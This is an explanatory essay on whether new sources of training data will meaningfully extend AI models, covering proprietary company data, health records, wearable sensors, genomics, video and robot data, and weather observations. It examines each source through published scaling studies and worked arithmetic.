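Companies may care more about bargaining power than about control over copies of their data. A reader replying to Depue's essay argues that owners of rare data gain bargaining power by waiting if that data becomes more valuable as models improve. The reader says many publishers who licensed their text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it, and expects large companies to insist that AI providers keep none of their data.

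Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned businesses in July 2026 that AI labs were stealing their know-how, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Microsoft sells AI services to the same businesses, so the warning also helped its marketing. Software companies have acted on similar fears. The Information reported in July 2025 that Salesforce, Figma and others were restricting AI startups' access to customer data, even when the customers had agreed to share it.

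Attribution-based control would not fully remove this objection. Suppose an insurer's claims files help it price policies better than its rivals, and this advantage is worth $1 million a year. A single payment of $1.8 million, the top of the range in the brokers' pitches, would cover less than two years of it. Keeping the files secret and renting out an expert trained on them would not protect the advantage much, because rivals could buy the expert's answers. The insurer could refuse to sell to rivals, but it might then lose the expert's best customers.

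Refusing to sell, however, works only if the data is unusual. If ten insurers have similar files, a developer needs only one to sell, and the other nine lose their advantage without being paid. Google now has the right to an airline's internal messages, which makes the next airline's archive less valuable to Google. Companies with ordinary records may therefore do better to sell early, while those with rare records have the most reason to refuse.

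The reader who replied to Depue would prefer models that learn as they are used, inside each company's own systems, and send nothing back to the developer. An insurer's model would improve by handling the insurer's claims. Most private data would stay out of general training sets permanently, but the companies that own it would still get much of the benefit.

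## Whether medical records and devices will supply much more

The case for medicine as the next great store of training data runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of what happens in a body goes unmeasured. A healthy adult might have a blood test once a year.
2. Sensors are getting cheaper, and millions of people already wear one.
3. Hospitals increasingly keep their records on computers.
4. The medical data of the future will therefore dwarf today's.

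The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the fourth follows from them if one counts readings. But the argument matters for AI only if the new data would also improve models. Researchers have tested whether it does for several kinds of medical data, with mixed results.

### How much exists and how much models have used

Cosmos pools health records from 310 health systems that use software from the company Epic. By August 2025 it covered 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters, such as office visits and hospital stays. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) prepared the records of 118 million of those patients for a family of models called Comet, described in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. These records came to 151 billion tokens, each representing an item such as a diagnosis code, a laboratory result or a gap in time.

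That is less than half a percent of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens of training data. The records average about 1,280 tokens per patient, so if all eight billion people had equally detailed records, the total would be about 10 trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because a token here is a medical code rather than a piece of a word, and Waxler and colleagues left out doctors' notes, images and vital signs. Still, coded health records contain much less data than one might expect from the number of patients.

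Wearable devices produce far more. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's SensorFM was trained on over 2 billion hours of readings from 5 million people. The paper also gives the total as more than a trillion minutes, but 2 billion hours is 120 billion minutes. Five million people wearing a watch all year would generate 44 billion hours, so the model used less than 5% of what its participants could supply in a year. Apple trained a model on 2.5 billion hours from 162,000 people, according to a survey of datasets in *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Apple's model used hourly summaries while Google's used readings for each minute, so Google's dataset is about 50 times larger.

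Recordings from hospital equipment are scarcer. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 398,204 hours of waveforms, such as heart traces, for the Aether models described in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*. Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained SleepFM on about 585,000 hours of overnight sleep-laboratory recordings from some 65,000 people. SleepFM can estimate the risk of 130 conditions from one night's recording with reasonable accuracy.

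Medical imaging is the least used of these sources relative to its size. The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates the world total at 4.2 billion radiological examinations a year. Dancette, Khlaut and colleagues (2025) trained the radiology model Curia on 150,000 CT and MRI examinations, nearly the whole output of one large hospital over several years.

| Kind of data | A measure of what exists | Used for one model |
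|---|---|---|
| Coded health records | 300 million patients in Cosmos | 118 million patients, a tenth of them kept for testing (Comet) |
| Wearables | 44 billion hours a year from 5 million full-time wearers | 2 billion hours (SensorFM) |
| Medical images | 4.2 billion radiological examinations a year | 150,000 examinations (Curia) |

### Models trained on health records

Comet models a patient's history as a sequence of events and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next token. To estimate a risk, it generates many possible futures for the patient. If 12 of 60 futures include a stroke, it estimates the risk of stroke at 20%.

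To find out how large such models should be, Waxler and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four fixed amounts of compute. As with text, the best model size and number of training tokens both grew roughly with the square root of compute. But the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text.

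At that ratio, about 1,000 tokens per parameter, the dataset's 136 billion training tokens are enough to train a model with only 136 million parameters without repeating any. The largest Comet model has a billion parameters and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, so it went through the records more than twelve times. If repeats lose value at the rate Muennighoff and colleagues measured for text, this was worth about 1.2 trillion fresh tokens. A model ten times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, about as many as the coded records of everyone on Earth would contain, so developers of this kind of model could run short of data.

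Medical predictions are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The largest Comet model scored 0.770 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, compared with 0.717 for the best model the researchers trained specifically for that task.

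Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat specialised models, and it improved with size. But it did worse than them at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why. Bigger Comet models also used more compute, and the researchers did not train the same model on fewer patients, so their results can't show how much another 100 million patients' data would help.

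Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their model, Delphi-2M, predicts over 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Adding participants lowered the loss and made larger models worthwhile, but even with the full dataset, the largest worthwhile model had only about 2 million parameters.

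Delphi-2M predicted the next diagnosis with an average AUC of 0.76, which fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. When the researchers applied it without retraining to the records of 1.93 million Danes, its AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test, so most of what it had learned carried over to another country's health system.

A single blood measurement, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better, though, than Delphi-2M did from a person's whole diagnostic history. This is expected, since doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes. But it means that for some diseases, one well-chosen test per person would improve predictions more than a longer list of past diagnoses.

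### What a thousandfold increase in wearable data achieved

SensorFM gives the clearest test of whether more data from devices makes a better model. It takes in 34 measurements for each minute of a day, including heart rate, movement and skin temperature, and learns by filling in readings that the researchers hide. In one set of runs, Narayanswamy and colleagues kept the same design, with about 100 million parameters, and raised the number of people in the training data from 5,000 to 5 million. They measured the model's error on people it had not seen, then tested how well its internal representations predicted health conditions and other personal facts.

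| People in the training data | Error in filling in readings | Average AUC on 20 prediction tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.082 | 0.634 |
| 50,000 | 0.466 | 0.692 |
| 500,000 | 0.299 | 0.746 |
| 5 million | 0.285 | 0.752 |

The researchers put all the measurements on a common scale, on which always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. With data from 5,000 people, the model did slightly worse than that. The first tenfold increase in data cut its error by 57% and the second by 36%. The third added 4.5 million people but cut the error by only 5% and raised the average AUC by 0.006.

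Training time was not quite constant, because the researchers stopped the two smallest runs early when the model began to overfit. Those rows therefore partly show the effect of using a model too large for its data. In the largest run, 100 million parameters may be too few to make use of data from 5 million people. With a thousand times more data, the error of the study's smallest model, which had about 140,000 parameters, fell only from 0.428 to 0.414.

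Narayanswamy and colleagues therefore recommend increasing data and model size together, and say this approach has not reached its limit. When they did so in tenfold steps, the error fell from 0.428 to 0.351, then to 0.307 and 0.285. Each step still reduced the error, but by only about half as much as the step before.

Such limits are hard to interpret. In an earlier Google study, *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*, Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues (2024) used up to 40 million hours of data from 165,000 people and saw little benefit beyond about 10 million hours. They suspected that one reason, among others, was that five-hour stretches of data were too easy for the model. SensorFM works with whole days and kept improving well past 10 million hours, so the plateau probably reflected the method more than the data.

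*Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that most demonstrations of scaling used similar devices worn in the same place, and that differences between devices might interfere with scaling in ordinary use. SensorFM partly answers this because its data came from many models of watch and fitness tracker, but all of them were Fitbit or Google Pixel devices.

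Results for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, are less encouraging. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models with a few million parameters matched or beat much larger ones. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) found that models trained with some combinations of method and dataset did not improve consistently with more data.

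Schuetz and colleagues compared wearable models on data from 11,894 users of a Stanford heart-study app. They rebuilt Apple's model and Google's LSM-2, a forerunner of SensorFM, because neither company had released the originals. LSM-2 did best overall, reducing error by 16.5% compared with a simple linear model. An older machine-learning method using 495 hand-designed features reduced error by 12.3%, and the Apple model reduced it by 5.3%.

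On medical conditions, none of the complex models beat the linear one. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since only the linear model received each person's age, sex and body-mass index. Apple's design was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on a small fraction of the hours Apple had used and lacked enough data to make its own prediction in 62.7% of cases. Still, a doctor may be able to guess much of what watch data shows about disease from age and weight. SensorFM, however, beat predictions from demographic facts alone on 24 of 30 tasks.

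None of these experiments added medical data to the training set of a general language model. Google instead gave SensorFM's predictions to its Gemini model, which wrote health summaries for 31 people. Four doctors rated these summaries higher than ones Gemini wrote from demographic facts and daily statistics alone. The doctors often disagreed about individual summaries, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. If this approach works, chatbots could benefit from wearable data without developers adding it to the pretraining data.

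### Many readings, little information

A heart-rate sensor that takes a reading every second produces 31,536,000 readings a year. Suppose that nine in ten are the same as the reading before, and the rest are one beat higher or lower, equally often. The information in each new reading, given the last one, is then

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.57 \text{ bits}$$

A heart rate reading stored as one byte takes up 8 bits, and about 93% of the file is redundant. Much of the remainder is noise or the effect of climbing stairs. Google's devices already measure heart rate every second but keep only an average for each minute, which saves battery and storage.

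Suppose doctors want to know which of two drugs better prevents heart attacks. They give each drug to 1,000 patients chosen at random, and 100 patients on the first drug have a heart attack, compared with 70 on the second. Recording which drug each patient took and whether they had a heart attack takes two bits per patient, or 500 bytes for all 2,000. Those 500 bytes are fairly good evidence that the second drug works better. A year of heart-rate readings from the same patients would fill 63 gigabytes, but doctors couldn't use them to compare the drugs without a record of who took which one.

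More frequent readings help when the symptom is itself a rapid change. Minute averages, for example, hide variation between heartbeats. Schuetz and colleagues also found that LSM-2's advantage over the linear model fell from 16.6% to 4.5% when they gave it hourly data and a smaller training group, mostly because of the hourly data.

### Outcomes are scarcer than signals

A model can learn patterns in heart rates from unlabeled data, but it needs data that includes diagnoses to learn to predict them, and such data is scarce. SensorFM was trained on data from 5 million people, but the researchers had information about cardiovascular diagnoses for only 1,524 others. About 35 of those (2.3%) reported such a diagnosis.

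Li and colleagues measured how much labels matter. They trained more than 100 Aether models on hospital waveforms, then used varying numbers of labelled patients to teach them eight tasks, such as predicting sepsis or death. They fitted this formula for the average error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{P^{0.296}}{A N^{-0.513} + B D^{-0.050}}}$$

The error is one minus the AUC. P is the number of labelled patients per task, N is the number of parameters, D is the hours of waveforms seen in training, and A and B are constants. With no labelled patients, the error is one half, the same as guessing.

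For a model with 720 million parameters, 36.3 million hours of training and 1,222 labelled patients, the formula gives an error of 33.5%. Doubling the labelled patients lowers it to 31.2%, while doubling the hours lowers it only to 33.1%. Matching the gain from doubling the labelled patients would take nearly 70 times as many hours.

This exaggerates the difference for anyone deciding whether to collect new recordings. Aether had only 398,204 distinct hours, so reaching 36.3 million hours meant repeating them about 91 times. New hours from other patients would presumably help more than repeating the same ones again.

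Unlabelled data can also partly make up for missing labels. By the same formula, training on 36.3 million hours of unlabelled data instead of 120,000 cuts the number of labelled patients needed for a given error by 61%. This is probably the best argument for collecting large amounts of sensor data even when few outcomes are recorded.

### What happened to the genomic forecast

Forecasts of medical data have a mixed record. Stephens and colleagues predicted in *Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?* (2015) that by 2025 genomics would need 2 to 40 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes) of new storage a year. They expected laboratories to have sequenced between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes by then.

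Public collections are far smaller. *Logan* (Chikhi et al., 2024) puts the largest open archive of sequencing data at 5 × 10¹⁶ DNA bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. At one byte per base, that is 50 petabytes, a fortieth of the lowest forecast for a single year. UK Biobank, one of the largest collections of complete human genomes, has about 490,000, so reaching 100 million would take some 200 such projects. Companies and hospitals hold more, but nobody has published a reliable total, so the low end of the forecast can't be ruled out.

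The shortfall doesn't seem to have held back models of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2, one of the largest, on 9.3 trillion bases from all the main branches of life, less than one five-thousandth of the open archive. Much of the archive is repetitive because laboratories read each stretch of a genome many times to catch errors. Human genomes also typically differ from the standard reference genome at only 4 to 5 million of about 3.1 billion positions, so another one mostly repeats data already used for training.

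Variety seems to have mattered more. An earlier version, Evo, was trained only on the genomes of bacteria, similar single-celled organisms and the viruses that infect them. Adding animals, plants and fungi let Evo 2 make useful predictions about human genes. For safety reasons, its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model predicts those viruses poorly, and adding a million more human genomes would not change that.

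Those genomes would be much more useful for medicine if they came with health records, because researchers could then look for small genetic differences associated with disease. For that purpose, health outcomes are again scarcer than sequences.

### Records of care are not records of health

A health record shows what a clinic noticed, did and charged for. Comet's procedures and diagnoses, for example, both come from codes that clinics use in billing. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that such codes don't always match what happened to the patient. They cite an earlier study of Cosmos in which the diagnosis codes gave lower rates of lupus than expected.

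Early mistakes in the record can also affect predictions. The largest Comet model gave most patients with joint diseases at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis at some point in the year before diagnosis, whatever their eventual diagnosis. Osteoarthritis is common, but the researchers think doctors' imprecise early diagnoses also contributed.

Gaps in medical records can also create false patterns. UK Biobank has hospital records for some participants and periods but not others. Septicaemia, a blood infection, nearly always appears in hospital records, so people whose hospital records are missing seem never to have had it. Delphi-2M learned this pattern and predicted a rate of septicaemia eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Some of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues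 attribute part of it to gaps in the data. Adding more records with the same gaps would only reinforce the false pattern.

The people in these datasets also differ from the general population. UK Biobank's volunteers are richer, better educated and more often white than other Britons. In Schuetz and colleagues' dataset, 77% of participants are men, and half contributed less than about a week of data. Comet's dataset excludes children and anyone without two in-person visits within two years, which leaves out many people who rarely see a doctor. Collecting more data from the same sorts of people would not make these datasets more representative.

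### Consent and access

Most of the records that could help already exist, but OpenMined notes that health data is split among hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients. In 2023 more than 60% of US hospitals reported a major barrier to exchanging information, and about 70% still used fax machines, according to Bloomberg's editorial *AI Will Transform Medicine. There's Just One Catch* (2024). The editorial calls for US agencies to build a large anonymised dataset for AI training.

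Cosmos shows that pooling records on a large scale is possible, but only the health systems that contribute data can use it. US privacy law lets hospitals share records without patients' consent once they have removed identifying details, which makes such collections easier to build. However, long medical histories can be distinctive enough to identify someone without a name.

When researchers ask, many people agree to share their data. The Stanford app let participants choose between sharing with Stanford alone or with qualified researchers worldwide, and the dataset for outside researchers included 11,894 of the 16,993 users (70%). But these users had already volunteered for a health study, and they were not agreeing to let an AI company use their full medical records.

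The European Union will instead require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes, including research and the training of AI systems. The law, called the European Health Data Space, came into force in March 2025 and lets patients opt out. A developer will apply to a public body for a permit, work inside a secure computing environment, and take away only anonymous results. As with the methods for training on data that stays with its owner, a finished model might still have memorised someone's records.

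Under the law's original timetable, these rules apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to genomic data from 2031. They could eventually open up records covering some 450 million people. At Comet's rate of 1,280 tokens per patient, the coded part of those records would total about 600 billion tokens, four times the Comet dataset but less than 2% of what DeepSeek used.

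## Whether sensors, video and robots will supply the next large body of data

Medical devices are only a small share of the world's sensors. Cameras, cars, satellites and factory machines also record continuously, and nobody has to write anything for them to do so. If n devices each take r readings a second for t seconds, together they produce

$$n \times r \times t$$

readings. People have only so many hours in which to type, but this product can grow for as long as manufacturers keep making sensors. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera chips in 2020 alone. If every one of those recorded nonstop for a year, the result would be 2.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, over a thousand times as much as Epoch AI estimates is online.

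The number of readings, then, has no ceiling. What they reveal about any one thing does have one, because sensors that measure the same thing tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two sensors have a correlation of ρ, then n sensors are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a city puts 1,000 thermometers on similar roofs, and sunshine raises their readings together, so that the correlation between readings, ρ, is 0.1. They would estimate the city's temperature about as well as 10 independent thermometers, and so would a million of them. Adding sensors helps much more when they record something the existing ones missed.

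### What a four-year-old sees

Yann LeCun has made the best-known comparison between what people see and what models read. In his 2024 version, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a large model's training text comes to 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second:

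$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20 \text{ million} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By those figures, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and interacting with it, not from language.

LeCun has since changed both sides of the comparison. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* describes a version that assumes 10¹⁴ bytes of text and an optic nerve that carries one megabyte a second. The child's total is then about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴. He used the same totals in Paris in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The child and the model are now roughly level, contrary to that headline. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, come to about twice the unrounded figure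 for the child.

The amount of visual data depends on where along the visual system one counts it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate for the human retina, scaled up from guinea pig recordings. *The restless brain* gives lower figures for the same pathway.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Bytes in 16,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
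| Light reaching the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Optic nerve (LeCun, 2024) | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Output of the retina (Xie and Alanwar) | 10⁷ | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

The last row is 70 gigabytes, far less than any large training set.

The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, raised the usual objection that language is already highly compressed while raw vision is not. Two views of a kitchen a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. LeCun grants that video is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. His argument has some merit. Ten thousand frames of a motionless cup add very little information, yet a child who sees enough cups learns that objects don't vanish. But learning this depends much more on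 the variety of examples than on the number of bytes.

People born blind are harder for LeCun's argument to explain. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that their judgments of animals' shape, texture and size largely agree with those of sighted people, and differ most on colour. People born blind learned much of this from language, but they can also touch things and move around, which a language model can't. The evidence therefore counts against the need for vision more than against the need for physical experience.

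LeCun has a stake in the question. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds models of the physical world, and raised a reported $1 billion for it.

### How many tokens are in a video

To feed video to a model, developers usually cut each frame into small squares and convert each square into a vector, or token, which the model handles much as it handles a word. A 256-by-256-pixel frame cut into 16-by-16-pixel squares gives 256 tokens. Developers can reduce the count by skipping frames or merging squares that barely change, so the same hour of video can yield very different numbers of tokens.

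| Way of counting | Tokens in one hour | Tokens in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every square of every frame, at 30 frames a second | 28 million | 28 trillion |
| Every square of one frame a second | 920,000 | 920 billion |
| Epoch AI's text equivalent, 30 tokens a second | 108,000 | 108 billion |
| Only the words people speak, at 150 a minute | 11,000 | 11 billion |

A million hours of video is nearly as large as DeepSeek's training set by the first method, but 1/300 of its size by Epoch AI's method.

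Epoch AI treated each second of video as one image and counted each image as about 30 tokens. By one estimate, an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image. Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the two figures.

At that rate, Epoch AI estimates that online video amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens, 2.6 times its estimate for the raw text of the indexed web. Users upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, and Epoch AI assumed ten years of uploads at that pace and that YouTube holds 7% of all online video. These inputs give about 4,000 trillion tokens, so the published figure is accurate only to within a factor of several.

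If we count every square of every frame, the same video comes to about a million trillion tokens. A year of footage from all the camera chips made in 2020 would come to more than a billion trillion. Most of these tokens would show the same walls and roads, so such totals are poor evidence that data is nearly limitless.

Image compression gives some guidance on which count is fairer. Xie and Alanwar describe a method that stores an image as a caption plus a little extra information, then regenerates a realistic picture from 0.003 bits per pixel. That is about 25 bytes for a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, or six tokens of text. This favours the low counts for anything a caption can convey. But a robot may need details that this compression loses, such as exactly where a mug's handle is.

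### What models have learned from video

Next-token prediction has worked less well for video than for text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that predicting frames wastes effort on details that the earlier frames don't contain. If a camera pans across a room, for instance, no model can predict the pattern of a carpet that hasn't come into view.

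LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a video into a shorter abstract description, and another predicts the description of the missing part rather than its pixels. The description can omit a carpet's pattern but should keep the position of a moving ball. The main difficulty is stopping the encoder from giving every video the same description, since the predictions would then always be correct but useless.

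Meta tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), using more than a million hours of internet video. The model identified the movement in short clips 77.3% of the time. On kitchen footage, it scored 39.7% on a test of whether its five best guesses included the person's next action, higher than earlier models built for that task.

The researchers then trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot's movements. Given a picture of the desired result, the model chose movements that it predicted would lead there. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories, picking up objects and putting them down, without any training in those laboratories. The model had trained on about 16,000 times as much internet video as robot video, so its success is good evidence that ordinary video can reduce the need for robot data. However, picking up objects and putting them down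 is one of the simplest things a robot arm does.

In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used about 500,000 hours of driving data to study how well models predict the movements of other road users. Prediction error fell predictably as compute grew. The best model size grew about one and a half times as fast as the best amount of data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that for text the two should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best driving model would therefore be about four times as large and train on about two and a half times as much data.

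In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist reported a similar pattern for handling objects. It had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Training on more of this data improved results on later tasks. Models with about a billion parameters stopped benefiting, but those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

The largest collection so far is human video. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics announced DYNA-2, a robot model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person footage, or about 170 years of waking life. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* compares versions pretrained on different amounts of video. After some additional training on robot data, their combined score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

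One task, turning a key in a lockbox, went from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million. If it was one of the 14 and the combined score is a plain average, it accounts for 6.4 of the last 8 points, and the other tasks barely improved. Returns may have been shrinking on most tasks, or skills may appear suddenly once a model has enough data, in which case more might appear at the 10 million hours Dyna is aiming for.

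A million hours of footage is also more than sixty times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake. LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so robots must lack something besides footage.

### Turning a person's video into robot data

Lorica writes in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026) that human video is "useful raw material" but not robot experience. *EgoEngine* (2026) describes the difference as a visual gap, because the footage shows a human arm, and an action gap, because it contains no commands a robot could carry out.

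Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Robot*, tried to close both gaps on a large scale. They started with about 1,940 hours of first-person video of people handling objects and proceeded as follows:

1. They located 21 points on each hand in every frame, either from existing labels or with software that estimates the hand's pose.
2. They replaced the hand with a two-fingered gripper. Its thumb side is the person's thumb, and its other side is a blend of the index and middle fingertips:

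$$v = 0.7\,p_{\text{index}} + 0.3\,p_{\text{middle}}, \qquad \text{centre} = \frac{p_{\text{thumb}} + v}{2}, \qquad \text{opening} = \lVert p_{\text{thumb}} - v \rVert$$

3. They smoothed the movements and slowed them by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move much faster than remotely controlled robots.
4. They erased the human arm from the video and filled in the background.
5. They searched for a place to put the robot's base from which its arm could reach the positions in the recording, then calculated the joint angles for each frame.
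6. They drew the robot into the scene, using depth to work out which objects should hide parts of it.
7. They discarded clips with impossible movements, sudden jumps or too many bad frames, and had a vision-language model check that the robot still appeared to be doing the original task.

The team repeated the process for 15 kinds of robot and ended up with 18,561 hours. Drawing every robot into every hour would have given about 29,000 hours, so failures and filtering removed roughly a third. The final total still represents only 1,940 hours of human behaviour, because each recording is counted many times, like a web page that a model has rewritten several times.

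Wang and colleagues tested the data by pretraining two models on equal numbers of frames, one using only robot data and the other using half robot data and half converted video. Both models then practised the same simulated tasks.

| Simulated test | Robot data only | Half converted video |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| Randomised scenes | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 29.3% | 39.6% |
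| A different robot arm (UR5) | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| A different robot arm (Franka) | 7.0% | 5.3% |

The gain was largest for unfamiliar objects, probably because the human footage shows a wider range of things. In tests on a real robot, the best model, which was also trained on a few minutes of converted video of each scene, inserted screws 13 percentage points more often than the model trained without human video.

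Human video was a poor substitute for robot data, however. Without robot data in pretraining, the model scored 28.1% on the randomised scenes with raw video and 33.5% with video converted for all 15 robots. Combining the two raised the score to 37.3%, compared with 50.9% from robot data alone.

Preparing the footage is a large job. Lorica reports that Dyna had to raise its processing capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week. At the higher rate, 10 million hours would take about five months to process.

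### Weather forecasting, where instruments already suffice

Weather forecasting shows what sensor data can do under favourable conditions. Most AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Scientists combine old readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps, producing a complete map of the atmosphere for each hour. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European forecasting centre ECMWF.

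Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5. The model uses 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at about a million points on the globe. At one map every six hours, that comes to

$$227 \times 1.04 \text{ million} \times 57{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13}$$

or 13 trillion numbers, close to Llama 3's count of training tokens. Neighbouring points have similar weather, so far fewer of the numbers are independent, and GraphCast itself has only about 37 million parameters. In 2023 it beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 comparisons.

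GraphCast needs a processed map of today's weather as a starting point. Aardvark Weather, published in 2025, starts from the raw observations. It used about a tenth of the observations conventional systems use and still beat the main US government forecast on many measures, though on a much coarser grid than GraphCast's. But it was trained using ERA5, so it still depended on processed data for training, though not for forecasting. GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, learns from observations alone and makes useful forecasts up to about five days ahead. So raw observations can be enough, although the most accurate models have mostly relied on decades of work by physicists.

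Weather suits this approach unusually well. As with text, nobody has to label the data, because tomorrow's readings show whether today's forecast was right. Passive observation is also enough, because forecasters can't influence the weather and so don't need to predict the effects of intervening.

### Why recording is not enough

A robot's actions affect what happens next. LeCun describes a model of the world as predicting the next state from the current state and a possible action. Video shows the states but usually leaves out the action. Footage of a hand lifting an egg doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed, or what would have happened if they had pressed harder.

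*EgoEngine* reports a test, summarised in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), in which a robot trained directly on human video succeeded 3% of the time. Adding a step that worked out robot actions raised this to 43%, and the full conversion reached 51%. *DreamDojo* describes a model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video. Few recordings come with labelled actions, so the model uses latent actions, which are codes it infers from the video itself. These can represent visible movement, but they can't recover a force that left no visible trace.

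Recorded data can also train a robot to follow the wrong cue. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot model in scenes where the layout of the objects had always indicated the task during training. When they changed the instruction, the model never carried out the new one. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, the same kind of model succeeded 97% of the time. More recordings in which layout and instruction always agree would not have helped, because they don't show which of the two the robot should follow.

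Much of what sensors detect is also never stored. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, observe up to 40 million crossings of proton bunches a second and keep data from a few thousand at most. Their designers choose carefully what to keep, but nobody can recover the discarded data if it is later needed to train a model. *Ego2Robot* also loses information, because reducing a hand to a two-fingered gripper removes most of what the fingers were doing, and a surgeon's technique would be lost.

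Even very long recordings can miss rare events. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 500,000 hours of driving covers 12.5 million miles. If a certain kind of accident happens once in 100 million miles, the data has only about a 12% chance of containing at least one. Collecting a hundred examples would take around 400 million hours of driving.

Weather models have the same weakness. A team led from the University of Chicago removed all the strongest hurricanes, categories 3 to 5, from a model's training data and found that it could not forecast a category 5 storm. The model did better when the researchers removed these hurricanes from only one ocean, because the training data still included similar storms from elsewhere. Data from other places can therefore make up for some missing events, as long as similar events have happened somewhere.

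### Letting machines choose what to measure

The best reply to these objections is that machines can be sent to collect useful data. The World Economic Forum's *How to ensure AI's outcomes are no longer 'subject to available data'*, an opinion piece, describes inspectors who hang from ropes and take single readings by hand every few feet. It proposes using robots to scan whole structures instead, and its example is Gecko Robotics, a company that builds them. The piece reads partly as an advertisement, but a corroded pipe inside a power plant is a good example of something web video won't show.

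Choosing measurements well can also reduce how many a model needs. Suppose researchers want to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which a new material fails, and it could be anywhere in a range of 1,024 degrees. If they test at random temperatures, they will need about 2,000 tests on average to narrow it down that far. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, they need 10. The information from a test that the material fails with probability p is

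$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is one bit when p is one half but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Passive recordings consist mostly of the second kind of test, whose result was almost certain in advance. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, so the saving is usually smaller than two-hundredfold.

Automated laboratories can choose some of their own experiments. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders, analyses the product, and uses failed attempts to choose its next recipe. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside researchers later argued that its software had misidentified many of the products. Such a laboratory can add many errors to a dataset if its software misidentifies the products.

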